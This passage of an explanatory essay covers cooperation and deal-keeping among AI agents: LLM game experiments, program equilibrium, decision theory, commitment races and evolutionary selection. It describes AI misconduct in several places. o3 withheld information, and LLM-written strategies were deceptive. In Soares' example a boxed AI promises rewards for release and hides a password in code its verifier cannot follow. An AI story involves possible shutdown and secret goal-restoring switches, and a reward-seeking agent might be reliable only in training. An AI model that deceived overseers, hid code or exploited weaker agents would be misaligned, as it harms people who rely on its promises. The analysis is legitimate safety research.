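Four of the five models, each playing with copies of itself, paid about 20 units at every risk level above zero. When there was no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 still paid 20.9 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4, and only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which plan would earn more at different levels of risk, but they paid almost the same amounts in the game. Caution can't explain paying when there is no risk, though a very cautious player might pay at low risk.

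The models responded to their partners, but often badly. For four of the models, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in how much they paid, and the level of risk explained very little. Yet Qwen, when playing with five scripted partners that never paid, paid another 12 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach.

Strategies that work among copies of one model can also fail when a different model joins the group. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, because each contributed exactly its share. When a Qwen model replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

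Huynh and colleagues also simulated a population in which models copied those that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed less than its partners and so earned more. Groups then reached the target 47% of the time at a 90% risk, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents met many different partners, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Selection alone can't be relied on to increase cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that it did, but the rules of their experiment had made cooperation worthwhile.

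### Recall, roles and wording

Language models were probably trained on a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may be recalling its recommended strategies. Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 both mentioned tit for tat by name when explaining their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall can't account for their results, because they varied the chance of another round and had models play each other. But textbooks also explain that cooperation becomes harder when the future matters less. Affonso replaced the usual names of the moves with random letters, which makes the game harder to recognise by its wording, though not by its payoffs.

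Relying on recall matters less if a model applies what it remembers correctly, but the model may do worse in situations unlike those it remembers. Tewolde and colleagues found some sign of this. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and had more trouble with the traveller's dilemma, a less familiar game in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. GPT-5.2 often undercut its partner in the first round even when the game was going to repeat.

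A model may also be playing a role, such as the shrewd negotiator or the helpful assistant. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 often held information back, and it used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private notes, although the task had no market and no money. Better reasoning about incentives doesn't explain this, since o3 had nothing to lose by sharing. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld information on purpose but did badly because it wasn't competent enough.

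The stated goal can change the role. Huynh and colleagues told models that the only thing that mattered to them was their own final payoff. At zero risk, Claude Haiku's payments then fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. More neutral wording without this goal had little effect on either. This may help explain why Tewolde's models, which had instructions to maximise their own points, defected so consistently in single rounds. It also makes experiments that state a goal more relevant to agents like A and B, which care only about clips or tacks. (Finding out what a model wants when nobody gives it a goal requires a different kind of experiment.)

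The same model can behave very differently across experiments. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, whether it saw none of the earlier rounds or 80 of them. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in that experiment fell from 99% when it saw one earlier round to 25% when it saw 80. But Affonso found that Llama cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22% after its partner had defected. No single cooperation rate for Llama would therefore predict what it does in a new setting.

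## Agreements between agents that can read or predict each other

Repetition and reputation sustain a deal only if the agents expect further dealings. Programs may be able to keep deals without either, because one program can read another's code, run it, or be an exact copy of it. People can do very little of this. Even if A and B share the metal once and never meet again, any of these conditions might give them a reason to keep the deal.

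### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B each submit a program that decides whether to keep the deal or raid, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that keeps the deal if the other program is identical to it and raids otherwise. If both agents submit this program, each scores 3. If A submits anything else while B still submits it, B's program raids, so A gets at most 1. The same is true for B. Neither agent gains by switching to another program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

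The payoffs are the same as before, and there is still only one round. But A's choice of program now affects what B's program does, provided that neither agent can swap its program after the other has read it. Human institutions have something similar. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, in which each side commits itself on condition that the other does too. However, people cannot read each other's minds line by line, as these programs can read each other's code.

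Requiring an identical file makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment in one program makes the other defect, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Two agents that write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same text. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to work out the list in advance.

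Looser checks of an opponent's code are easy to cheat. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation on proof

Barasz and colleagues base cooperation on the other program's behaviour instead of on a comparison of texts. Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

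Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for proof about the other, so it might seem that the search would continue without result until both give up and raid.

1. The first program keeps the deal if it finds a proof that the second will, and the second keeps it if it finds a proof that the first will.
2. Suppose there were a proof that both keep the deal. Each program would then have the proof it was looking for, so both would keep the deal.
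3. A proof that both keep the deal would therefore make its own conclusion true, and anyone can prove this much just by examining the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, applies to exactly this situation. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof that both programs keep the deal. Both find it, and both keep the deal.

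The fourth step isn't trivial, because a proof system generally can't prove that everything it proves is true.

A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

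Critch and colleagues also describe a program that sounds friendlier, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other. Finding a proof that both will defect would make both defect and, as before, this means that both programs can find such a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since written the theory of such length-limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

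FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

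The main practical difficulty is that many programs are hard to prove anything about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if B is a large neural network, proofs about what it will do may be difficult or impossible. Searching for a proof can also take a very long time, although Critch and colleagues note that two programs that tried the right proof first would finish almost immediately.

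### Cooperation by simulation

A could instead simulate B's program and copy its choice. But if B's program does the same, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever acts.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) prevents an endless chain of simulations by giving each program a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. Suppose the chance is 5%. A's program keeps the deal immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates B's program and copies its choice. The simulated program follows the same rule, simulating A's program 95% of the time. The chain ends after 20 programs on average, counting the first. The last program keeps the deal, so the one that simulated it does too, and so on back to A. Two such programs therefore always cooperate.

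A program that always raids scores 5 against this one only 5% of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, so it would do better by keeping the deal and getting 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, since it in effect starts by cooperating and then copies the other side. With the metal payoffs, the program deters raiding if its chance of cooperating outright is at most one third. Correspondingly, tit for tat deters raiding if the discount factor is at least two thirds. However, a program that could tell when it was being simulated could keep the deal in the simulation and raid in the real interaction.

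With three agents, each program has two others to simulate, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go.

The next table shows what each program does against four kinds of opponent. The rewritten copy does the same thing as the original but has slightly different code.

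| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | Always keeps the deal | Always raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical code only | Keeps | Raids | Raids | Raids |
| FairBot | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Raids |
| PrudentBot | Keeps | Keeps | Raids | Raids |
| Simulation, 5% chance of cooperating outright | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Raids 95% of the time |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other.

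Language models may let agents read each other's strategies approximately, without formal proof, as in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others were deceptive despite this access.

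Agents may not need full information about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs became more common.

### Copies and near-copies

If A's partner is an exact copy of A, A may seem to need neither a proof nor a simulation. Like DeDeo's two perfectly rational agents, the copies will presumably make the same choice, so each gets 3 if A keeps the deal and 1 if A raids. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality and thought it could apply to people who merely knew that they reasoned alike.

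Decision theorists disagree about whether the argument works. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. A's choice doesn't affect what its copy does, and raiding leaves A better off whatever the copy does, so under this theory A should raid. Evidential decision theory recommends keeping the deal because A's choice is evidence about what its copy will do. Functional decision theory also recommends keeping the deal. It treats both choices as outputs of the same computation, so A determines both when it decides what that computation outputs.

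This dispute doesn't affect program equilibrium, because when A submits a program that B's program will read, A's choice causes B's program to behave differently. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit FairBot without departing from their theory.

An evidential reasoner can have reason to keep a deal even if its partner is not an exact copy of it. Suppose agent A gets 3 if both keep the deal, 1 if both raid, 5 if only A raids and 0 if only its partner raids, and A thinks its partner will make the same choice as A with probability *b*. If the partner would otherwise raid, keeping the deal is worth 3*b* to A and raiding is worth 1, so A should keep the deal if *b* is above 1/3. If the partner would otherwise do the opposite of what A does, raiding is worth *b* + 5(1 − *b*), so *b* has to be above 5/7. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found language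 models making both assumptions, the first more often, though some models reasoned causally instead.

Kundu and colleagues turn this idea into an equilibrium concept. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that each other agent will make the same change with some probability. If that probability is zero, the concept is the same as ordinary equilibrium. When the probability is one, the agents must choose the strategy that is best for them if they all use it, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate.

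*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) bases cooperation on similarity in a way that a causal decision theorist could accept. Each agent submits a policy, and before acting, the policies receive a number measuring how different they are, which may come from a mediator. In one example, each agent can either give the other 3 points or take 1 for itself. Each policy is a threshold, and the agent cooperates by giving the 3 points if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

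If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3 points each. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 points on average. But this makes the two policies less alike, so B defects 10% of the time and A loses 0.3 points. A therefore has no reason to change its threshold, even though it sees only one number and none of B's code.

Such policies may be hard to learn. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* randomly initialized two neural networks and let each learn its best response to the other, and they generally ended up defecting. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

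This kind of similarity concerns how agents make decisions, so A and B could be very similar even though one wants clips and the other wants tacks. But if two companies built them in completely different ways, or if A is much stronger than B, each may have little reason to expect the other to decide as it does.

### Merging or changing goals

Agents that can read and rewrite their own code might also make a deal by changing what they want. This is sometimes called a value handshake, and the merger of the paperclip and thumbtack AIs in Scott Alexander's story is an example.

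Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war over the 100 tonnes, and each side would lose 10 tonnes by fighting. A can then expect 50 tonnes from war, and B can expect 30. If they instead merge into a successor that uses 60 tonnes for clips and 40 for tacks, each product gets 10 tonnes more than it would on average from war. A therefore has reason to give up its original goal of making clips, because more clips can be expected if it does.

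They would have to write the new goal carefully. If the successor simply counted each clip as 0.6 points and each tack as 0.4, and a tonne of metal made equally many of either, it would make nothing but clips. It would divide the metal 60–40 if it maximised

clips^0.6 × tacks^0.4,

because it would then lose everything by neglecting either product.

After an ordinary split, the two agents may still fight if one grows stronger, which is the commitment problem behind many wars. A merged successor has no such rival to fight or defend against. But merging requires trust, because A might secretly keep a backup of its old self or add an instruction that turns the successor back into a pure clip maker. B would have to check the successor's code and everything A controls.

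An agent might also change its goals on its own to become a better partner. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argue that an AI has reason to do this when the change would serve its original goals, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it wants.

For example, A might promise B 10 tonnes of metal for chips that are worth 30 tonnes to A. Once A has the chips, it would rather keep the metal, so B doesn't deliver the chips. If A visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as losing 20 tonnes, it will hand over the metal, and B can safely deliver. A ends up 20 tonnes better off by its original goal.

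Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a paperclip AI whose programmers may switch it off. It knows that a promise to look after them wouldn't be credible, so it rewrites its goal to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips. Then it makes its code easier to understand, so that the programmers can see the change is real. Later it gives itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. By the time it is powerful enough to ignore the programmers, it no longer wants to. But it worries that its earlier self secretly installed a switch to restore the original goal, and it uses a lot of computing power looking for one.

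How much an AI would change its goals depends on its rivals. An AI that is far stronger than everyone else has no reason to change its goals for their sake. With a few powerful rivals, it would probably make some changes. If competition is so fierce that any disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect all the surviving AIs to end up with almost the same goal, one suited to influencing each other, and A might then care very little about paperclips. But they also note that if A can change its goals, others have less reason to count on it to protect its reputation, since it may later become an agent that doesn't need one.

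### Too many possible agreements

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for programs that meet only once, and mutual raiding is still one of the possible outcomes.

Lopsided deals are possible too. Suppose A's program keeps the deal 60% of the time if B's program always keeps it, and raids every time otherwise. A averages 3.8 and B averages 1.8. B is exploited, but it would get at most 1 by refusing. A fairer program would suit B better, but a program written for one agreement usually won't cooperate with one written for a different agreement.

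Unequal outcomes are less of a problem when agents cooperate based on how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, with a reasonable measure of the difference between agents, the best equilibrium in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma is unique and treats both agents equally. An arbitrary measure can still support unequal outcomes, so the agents have to agree on the measure.

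Transparency also makes threats more effective. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that agents may find aggressive commitments more attractive if others can verify them. If B can see that A's program will attack unless it gets 60 tonnes, B can't dismiss the demand as a bluff. B could try to deter threats by using a program that never gives in to them. But if A has already committed to attacking if refused, the result will be the fight that both agents wanted to avoid.

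### Commitment races

Suppose a war would leave A and B with 35 tonnes each on average. If A has already locked in a demand for 60, B does better by accepting the remaining 40 than by fighting. A would likewise do better by accepting 40 if B had locked in a demand for 60, so each has reason to commit first.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that commitment races can trap consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such agents don't care whether their present options result from someone's earlier malicious behaviour, so once A has locked in its demand, B has no reason to refuse just because A was a bully. He warns that the rush to commit can be disastrous if agents commit too soon.

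The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which each of two AIs can make its successor demand 60% of a disputed resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand and end up fighting, which leaves each with 35 tonnes instead of 50.

More intelligence may not solve the problem of commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the weaker claim that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Agents could also agree on a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, but they would have to agree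 before either had committed to something else.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when agents' demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents therefore don't have to predict how the bargaining will go.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies agents that send representatives to bargain for them. The agents can tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently than the agents do.

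In the earlier example where A has a 70% chance of winning, war is worth 60 tonnes to A and 20 to B. A and B could tell their representatives to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, instead of fighting, if they fail to agree. The lottery is worth 70 tonnes to A and 30 to B, which is 10 more to each than war.

This change alone might not be safe, because representatives with less to lose from failure might make bolder demands, and bargaining might fail more often. A and B therefore also tell their representatives to value the lottery exactly as they would have valued the war. If the representatives then bargain as they would have before, successful negotiations have the same result and failed ones do less harm.

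Safe Pareto improvements only partly solve the problem of commitment races. They don't stop both sides from demanding 60%. They also require A and B to coordinate on a particular improvement, and each may prefer a different one. Each must also know that the other will hold the lottery and accept the result, which brings back the problem of verifying code.

### Partners who can't read the code

Even if two superintelligences can make such agreements, a weaker agent may not benefit. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares disputes that AIs with a sophisticated decision theory would be generally friendly. A paperclip maximiser that cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma does so because it gets more paperclips that way. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on what the maximiser does.

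Soares is mainly concerned with humans who hope that an AI will reward them for releasing it. Suppose B is in the same position. It holds the key to a box that contains A, and A promises B half of everything it gains once free. B looks at A's code, doesn't really understand it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance A will keep its promise. If those odds are good enough for B, it opens the box. But B would have opened it whether or not A was honest, so A gains nothing by keeping its promise and gets twice as much by breaking it.

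A has a reason to keep its side of a deal only if B's decision depends on what A will actually do. A would then want B to understand its code, but it has an even stronger incentive to make B wrongly believe that B understands it. Soares imagines that A hides a password in a part of its code that B can't follow. A cooperates with any agent clever enough to find the password and cheats the rest, so it can exploit weak agents without losing strong partners. Soares adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify its promises could probably build one that was good to them without a bargain.

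One reply is that other strong agents might care how A treats weak ones. Suppose 10% of the agents A meets are as trusting as the rock, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that treat such partners well. With the metal payoffs, A averages 3 if it cooperates with everyone and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 if it raids the trusting ones, so it should cooperate with everyone. Soares accepts this reasoning but doubts that enough agents would impose the condition. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with programs that raid unconditional cooperators. A's best choice also depends on how much the other agents have to offer, and Soares thinks they would struggle to make up for half of everything A can reach.

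B might also ask for much less than half. If A's goal has diminishing returns, A would give up little by leaving B a small share, so even a slight chance that B's decision depends on A's honesty might be enough reason for A to keep the agreement. Soares replies that a superintelligence could study B closely enough to become almost certain that B's decision doesn't depend on its honesty.

B might find it easier to hire an inspector that understands A's code, but B must then be able to tell whether the inspector is honest. Simulating A requires less understanding, but B may not have the computing power to run a program much larger than itself. B could also rely on payment in advance, courts or repeated dealings instead of A's code. These can all work between agents that can't read each other, as long as B still has something A wants and can't simply take.

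## What evolution explains about cooperation, and whether it applies to AI

Code, courts and repeated dealings can give A and B a reason to keep a particular deal. Premise 5 is that selection will also make agents that strike and keep good deals more common. In nature this happens only under certain conditions, and without them selection works against cooperation.

### Nowak's five rules

Suppose a cooperator gives another agent a benefit *b* and loses *c* by doing so, while a defector gives nothing. Both *b* and *c* are changes in how many copies an agent leaves, which may have little to do with how well it achieves its goals. If *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and half the population cooperates, each agent receives 1.5 on average from random encounters, but cooperators also lose 1. Defectors therefore leave more copies, and they keep doing so until no cooperators remain. Everyone then gets 0, although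 each agent would get 2 if all cooperated.

The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006), describes five mechanisms that can prevent this. The last column of the table applies each rule to a case where the benefit is three times the cost.

| Mechanism | What matters | Cooperation can evolve if | If *b*/*c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | *r*, the relatedness of giver and receiver | *b*/*c* > 1/*r* | *r* above 1/3 |
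| Direct reciprocity | *w*, the chance that the same two meet again | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q*, the chance of knowing the other's reputation | *b*/*c* > 1/*q* | *q* above 1/3 |
| Networks | *k*, the average number of neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k* | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | *n*, the largest group size, and *m*, the number of groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* less than twice *m* |

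In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives spreads. It depends on relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If a gene leads its carrier to have one fewer offspring so that a sibling can have three more, the average gain to the gene is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. This exceeds the loss of 1, so the gene spreads. If the help went to a cousin instead, the gain would be only 3/8, and the gene would not spread.

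Robert Trivers proposed direct reciprocity in 1971 to explain why unrelated animals help each other. Two agents that play tit for tat, the rule that won Axelrod's tournaments, meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average, so each earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A defector gets *b* from a tit-for-tat player once and nothing after that. Tit for tat therefore holds its own against defectors if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, or *w* > *c*/*b*.

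With an even chance of another meeting, tit for tat earns 4 and the defector 3.

This explains how reciprocity lasts better than it explains how reciprocity starts. If nearly everyone defects, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 at each first meeting and gets nothing back. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, show that reciprocity may be unable to spread from this position, but that even a little of it can greatly reduce how closely related players must be for cooperation to spread. Suppose tit-for-tat players are rare but meet each other with probability *r*. If each meeting has an even chance of being followed by another, each tit-for-tat player earns 4*r* − (1 − *r*) on average, while the defectors around them earn almost nothing. Tit for tat then spreads if *r* is above 1/5. The threshold is 1/3 without repeated meetings and 1/21 with a 90% chance of another meeting.

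Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. If everyone else helps all but known defectors, a cooperator earns *b* − *c*, while a defector gets help only from those who haven't heard about it and earns *b*(1 − *q*). On a network, cooperators can survive in clusters where they mostly help each other. In group selection, defectors multiply faster than cooperators within a group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of defectors. (Biologists have argued for decades about how much group selection matters.)

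*Human cooperation* (2013), a later review that Nowak co-wrote, describes all five mechanisms as structures that determine who interacts with whom and how they compete to reproduce. None requires the agents to be alive or to have human feelings, which supports premise 6. But each depends on a particular structure, which a population of AI agents may lack.

### When the motives themselves evolve

Nowak's cooperators and defectors follow fixed rules. Agents like A and B choose actions that serve their goals, so we also need to know which goals selection favours. Economists study this by separating what an agent wants from what makes it multiply. The agent acts on its preferences, and the results determine how many copies it leaves. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) traces this method to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari.

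Whether evolution favors cooperation depends a great deal on whether agents can see each other's motives. Suppose A must decide whether to ship metal to B before B pays. If A doesn't ship, both get 1. If A ships and B pays, both get 2. If A ships and B doesn't pay, A gets 0 and B gets 3. An honest B dislikes cheating so much that it always pays, while a selfish B never does. If A can tell them apart, it ships only to the honest one, which gets 2 while the selfish one gets 1. Honesty therefore spreads, even though an honest B gives up a point each time it pays.

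If A can't tell honest partners from selfish ones, it ships to both as long as more than half of its possible partners are honest. Selfish partners then get 3 and honest ones get 2, so the selfish ones multiply until A no longer gains by shipping. Güth and Yaari found that a preference for reciprocity can survive when players know each other's preferences, and Güth and Hartmut Kliemt later reached a similar result for trustworthiness.

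In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a more general result for two-player games in which both players have the same options. If players can see each other's preferences, and any preferences can arise, a stable outcome must give the players the highest payoff they can get by acting alike. In the dilemma over the metal, a population that always raids is therefore unstable. Newcomers who raided everyone else but kept the deal with each other would do at least as well as the others in every meeting, and better when they met each other. DeDeo's tribal programs did something similar with their opening code.

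However, a motive that benefits an agent when others can see it needn't be kind. In some markets, a manager whose contract is known to reward sales as well as profits earns higher profits than one who is paid for profits alone, because rivals expect the firm to produce more and so produce less themselves. Similarly, an agent that visibly prefers war to a small share may get a large share, at least until it meets another agent with the same preference.

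When agents can't see each other's motives, the result depends on whether like meets like. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that selection then favours agents that maximise

(1 − *κ*)*π*(*x*, *y*) + *κπ*(*x*, *x*).

Here *π*(*x*, *y*) is the agent's payoff, measured in copies, when it does *x* and its partner does *y*. The second term, *π*(*x*, *x*), is the payoff it would get if its partner also did *x*. An agent with *κ* = 0 is purely selfish, and one with *κ* = 1 always does what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull find that the stable value of *κ* equals *σ*, the chance that a member of a rare new type meets another of its own type.

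A rare newcomer that does *x* when everyone else does *y* meets the others with probability 1 − *σ* and its own type with probability *σ*. When *κ* = *σ*, the formula therefore gives what the newcomer earns. If the existing agents already maximise this amount, no newcomer can do better by acting differently.

With the payoffs from the metal example, agents always raid if *σ* is 1/4 or less and always keep the deal if it is 2/3 or more. Between these values they sometimes raid and sometimes keep the deal. At 1/2, the value for siblings, they keep it two-thirds of the time. If agents meet at random, *σ* is zero and selection favours pure selfishness.

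An agent of this kind need not care about its partner, since the partner's payoff doesn't appear in the formula. It reasons much like the language models in Kundu and colleagues' study that assumed their partners would make the same choice. However, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main theorem about *Homo moralis* and a way to repair it. The paper finds that if agents can also settle into equilibria with mixed strategies, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

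Selection may also work against a goal like A's. A paperclip maker that turns all its metal into clips leaves no copies of itself, so one that uses half its metal to copy itself may soon outnumber it. A paperclip maker could avoid this by multiplying first and making clips later, but it would then behave much like any other agent that wants to multiply.

### Kin, neighbours and groups among AI agents

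Two copies of a language model share all their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If we treat this as a relatedness of 1, Hamilton's rule predicts that selection will favour any help that benefits the receiver more than it harms the giver. But this prediction holds only if the help leads to more copies of those weights. If a company pays for the same number of copies whatever they do for each other, selection does not favour helpfulness. And if every agent in a market runs on the same model, there are no rival types to select between.

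In Alger and Weibull's terms, *σ* is close to 1 when a company's agents all run on one model and deal mostly with each other, and close to 0 when a new model enters an open market and meets partners at random. Selection may therefore favour cooperation within a company more than cooperation with strangers. Kinship also gives A and B no reason to cooperate if they come from different developers and share neither weights nor goals.

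Direct and indirect reciprocity have closer counterparts among artificial agents. A long-lived agent with a memory and a fixed identity can meet the same partners again, though an agent that exists for one task can't. Identity systems could make *q*, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, very high. But indirect reciprocity also depends on agents using this information well, and the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did rather poorly with reputations.

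Networks seem less likely to sustain cooperation among artificial agents. A program that deals with 2,000 others has 2,000 neighbours, so by Nowak's rule, selection would favour simple cooperators only if the benefit they gave was more than 2,000 times what they gave up to provide it. A marketplace could limit each agent to a few regular partners, but the agents would then lose much of the advantage of being able to search widely for a good deal.

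Whether group selection favours cooperation among AI agents depends on how developers organise them. If five companies each run up to 1,000 agents, the benefit of cooperating has to be more than 1 + 1,000/5 = 201 times the cost. With 1,000 teams of up to five agents, it has to be only slightly more than the cost. The formula assumes that teams grow and split on their own, much as animal colonies do, but a company could instead copy a whole team that works well. Such copying would favour cooperation inside the team, though not necessarily with anyone outside it.

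A developer could also reveal an agent's motives by publishing its code or training rules. As with inspection before a deal, this helps honest agents only if what is published is hard to fake.

### Training is not natural selection

Developers train most large AI models by gradient descent. The training program measures how well the model did, then adjusts all the model's weights slightly in the direction that should improve the score. As in natural selection, successful behaviour becomes more common. But gradient descent can work on a single model, without a population, offspring or a struggle to survive. Training favours an urge to stay alive or gather metal only if that urge helps the score.

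Whether training favours cooperation depends on what it rewards. Suppose two copies of a model play the game over the metal, and training scores each copy only on its own points. Raiding scores more whatever the other copy does, so training reinforces raiding even though the copies have identical weights. If training instead scores each copy on their combined points, keeping the deal always scores more. A developer could also have each of several models play against copies of itself and select the one with the highest average score. A model that keeps deals would then beat a model that raids, with an average of 3 points against 1.

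Training can also reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and rewarded traits including truthfulness and fairness. The models improved on dozens of tests of beneficial behaviour, including in areas they weren't trained on, and the improvement held up under adversarial pressure. This is good evidence that developers can train models to have the traits of a good partner. It leaves open whether buyers would keep choosing such models if less scrupulous ones earned more.

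Training may also leave some motives to chance. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a task that can be completed in two ways for the same reward. Training can then strengthen whichever way the model tended towards at the start. If the reward doesn't depend on how a model treats a partner it will never meet again, the model's earlier training on human text might determine how it treats that partner. Natural selection likewise doesn't act on traits that don't affect survival, but these differ from the traits that don't affect an AI's reward.

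An AI might also learn to seek reward itself. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that this becomes more likely as training becomes more varied, because thinking about what earns a reward works in more settings than a narrow habit does. Such an agent might keep deals whenever it expected a reward for doing so, which would make it a reliable partner during training but perhaps not afterwards.

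After training, developers choose which models to release, customers choose which to use, and companies imitate successful rivals. This is closer to natural selection than training is. A customer who wants an agent to bargain for them will usually prefer one that gets them more, whether or not it leaves the other side better off. In Anthropic's market, for example, any seller would have preferred the model that got more for the broken bike. But customers will also avoid an agent that nobody else will deal with, so cheating hurts a product to the extent that victims can find out which product cheated them.

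Whoever runs a marketplace can change which agents do well in it. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) simulated firms that could commit to adopting different technologies instead of competing with the same one. The firms tended to copy others that did better. For the same budget, rewarding firms that kept their commitments led to more coordination than punishing those that broke them.

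### Hendrycks on why selection would favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects natural selection among AIs to go badly for us overall. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions can hold without biology or ordinary reproduction. For example, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread by imitation.

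Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three conditions, because different users will want different agents, developers will build new agents from old ones, and the most useful will spread. Selection could also work much faster than in nature, since a new generation of software might take minutes to produce.

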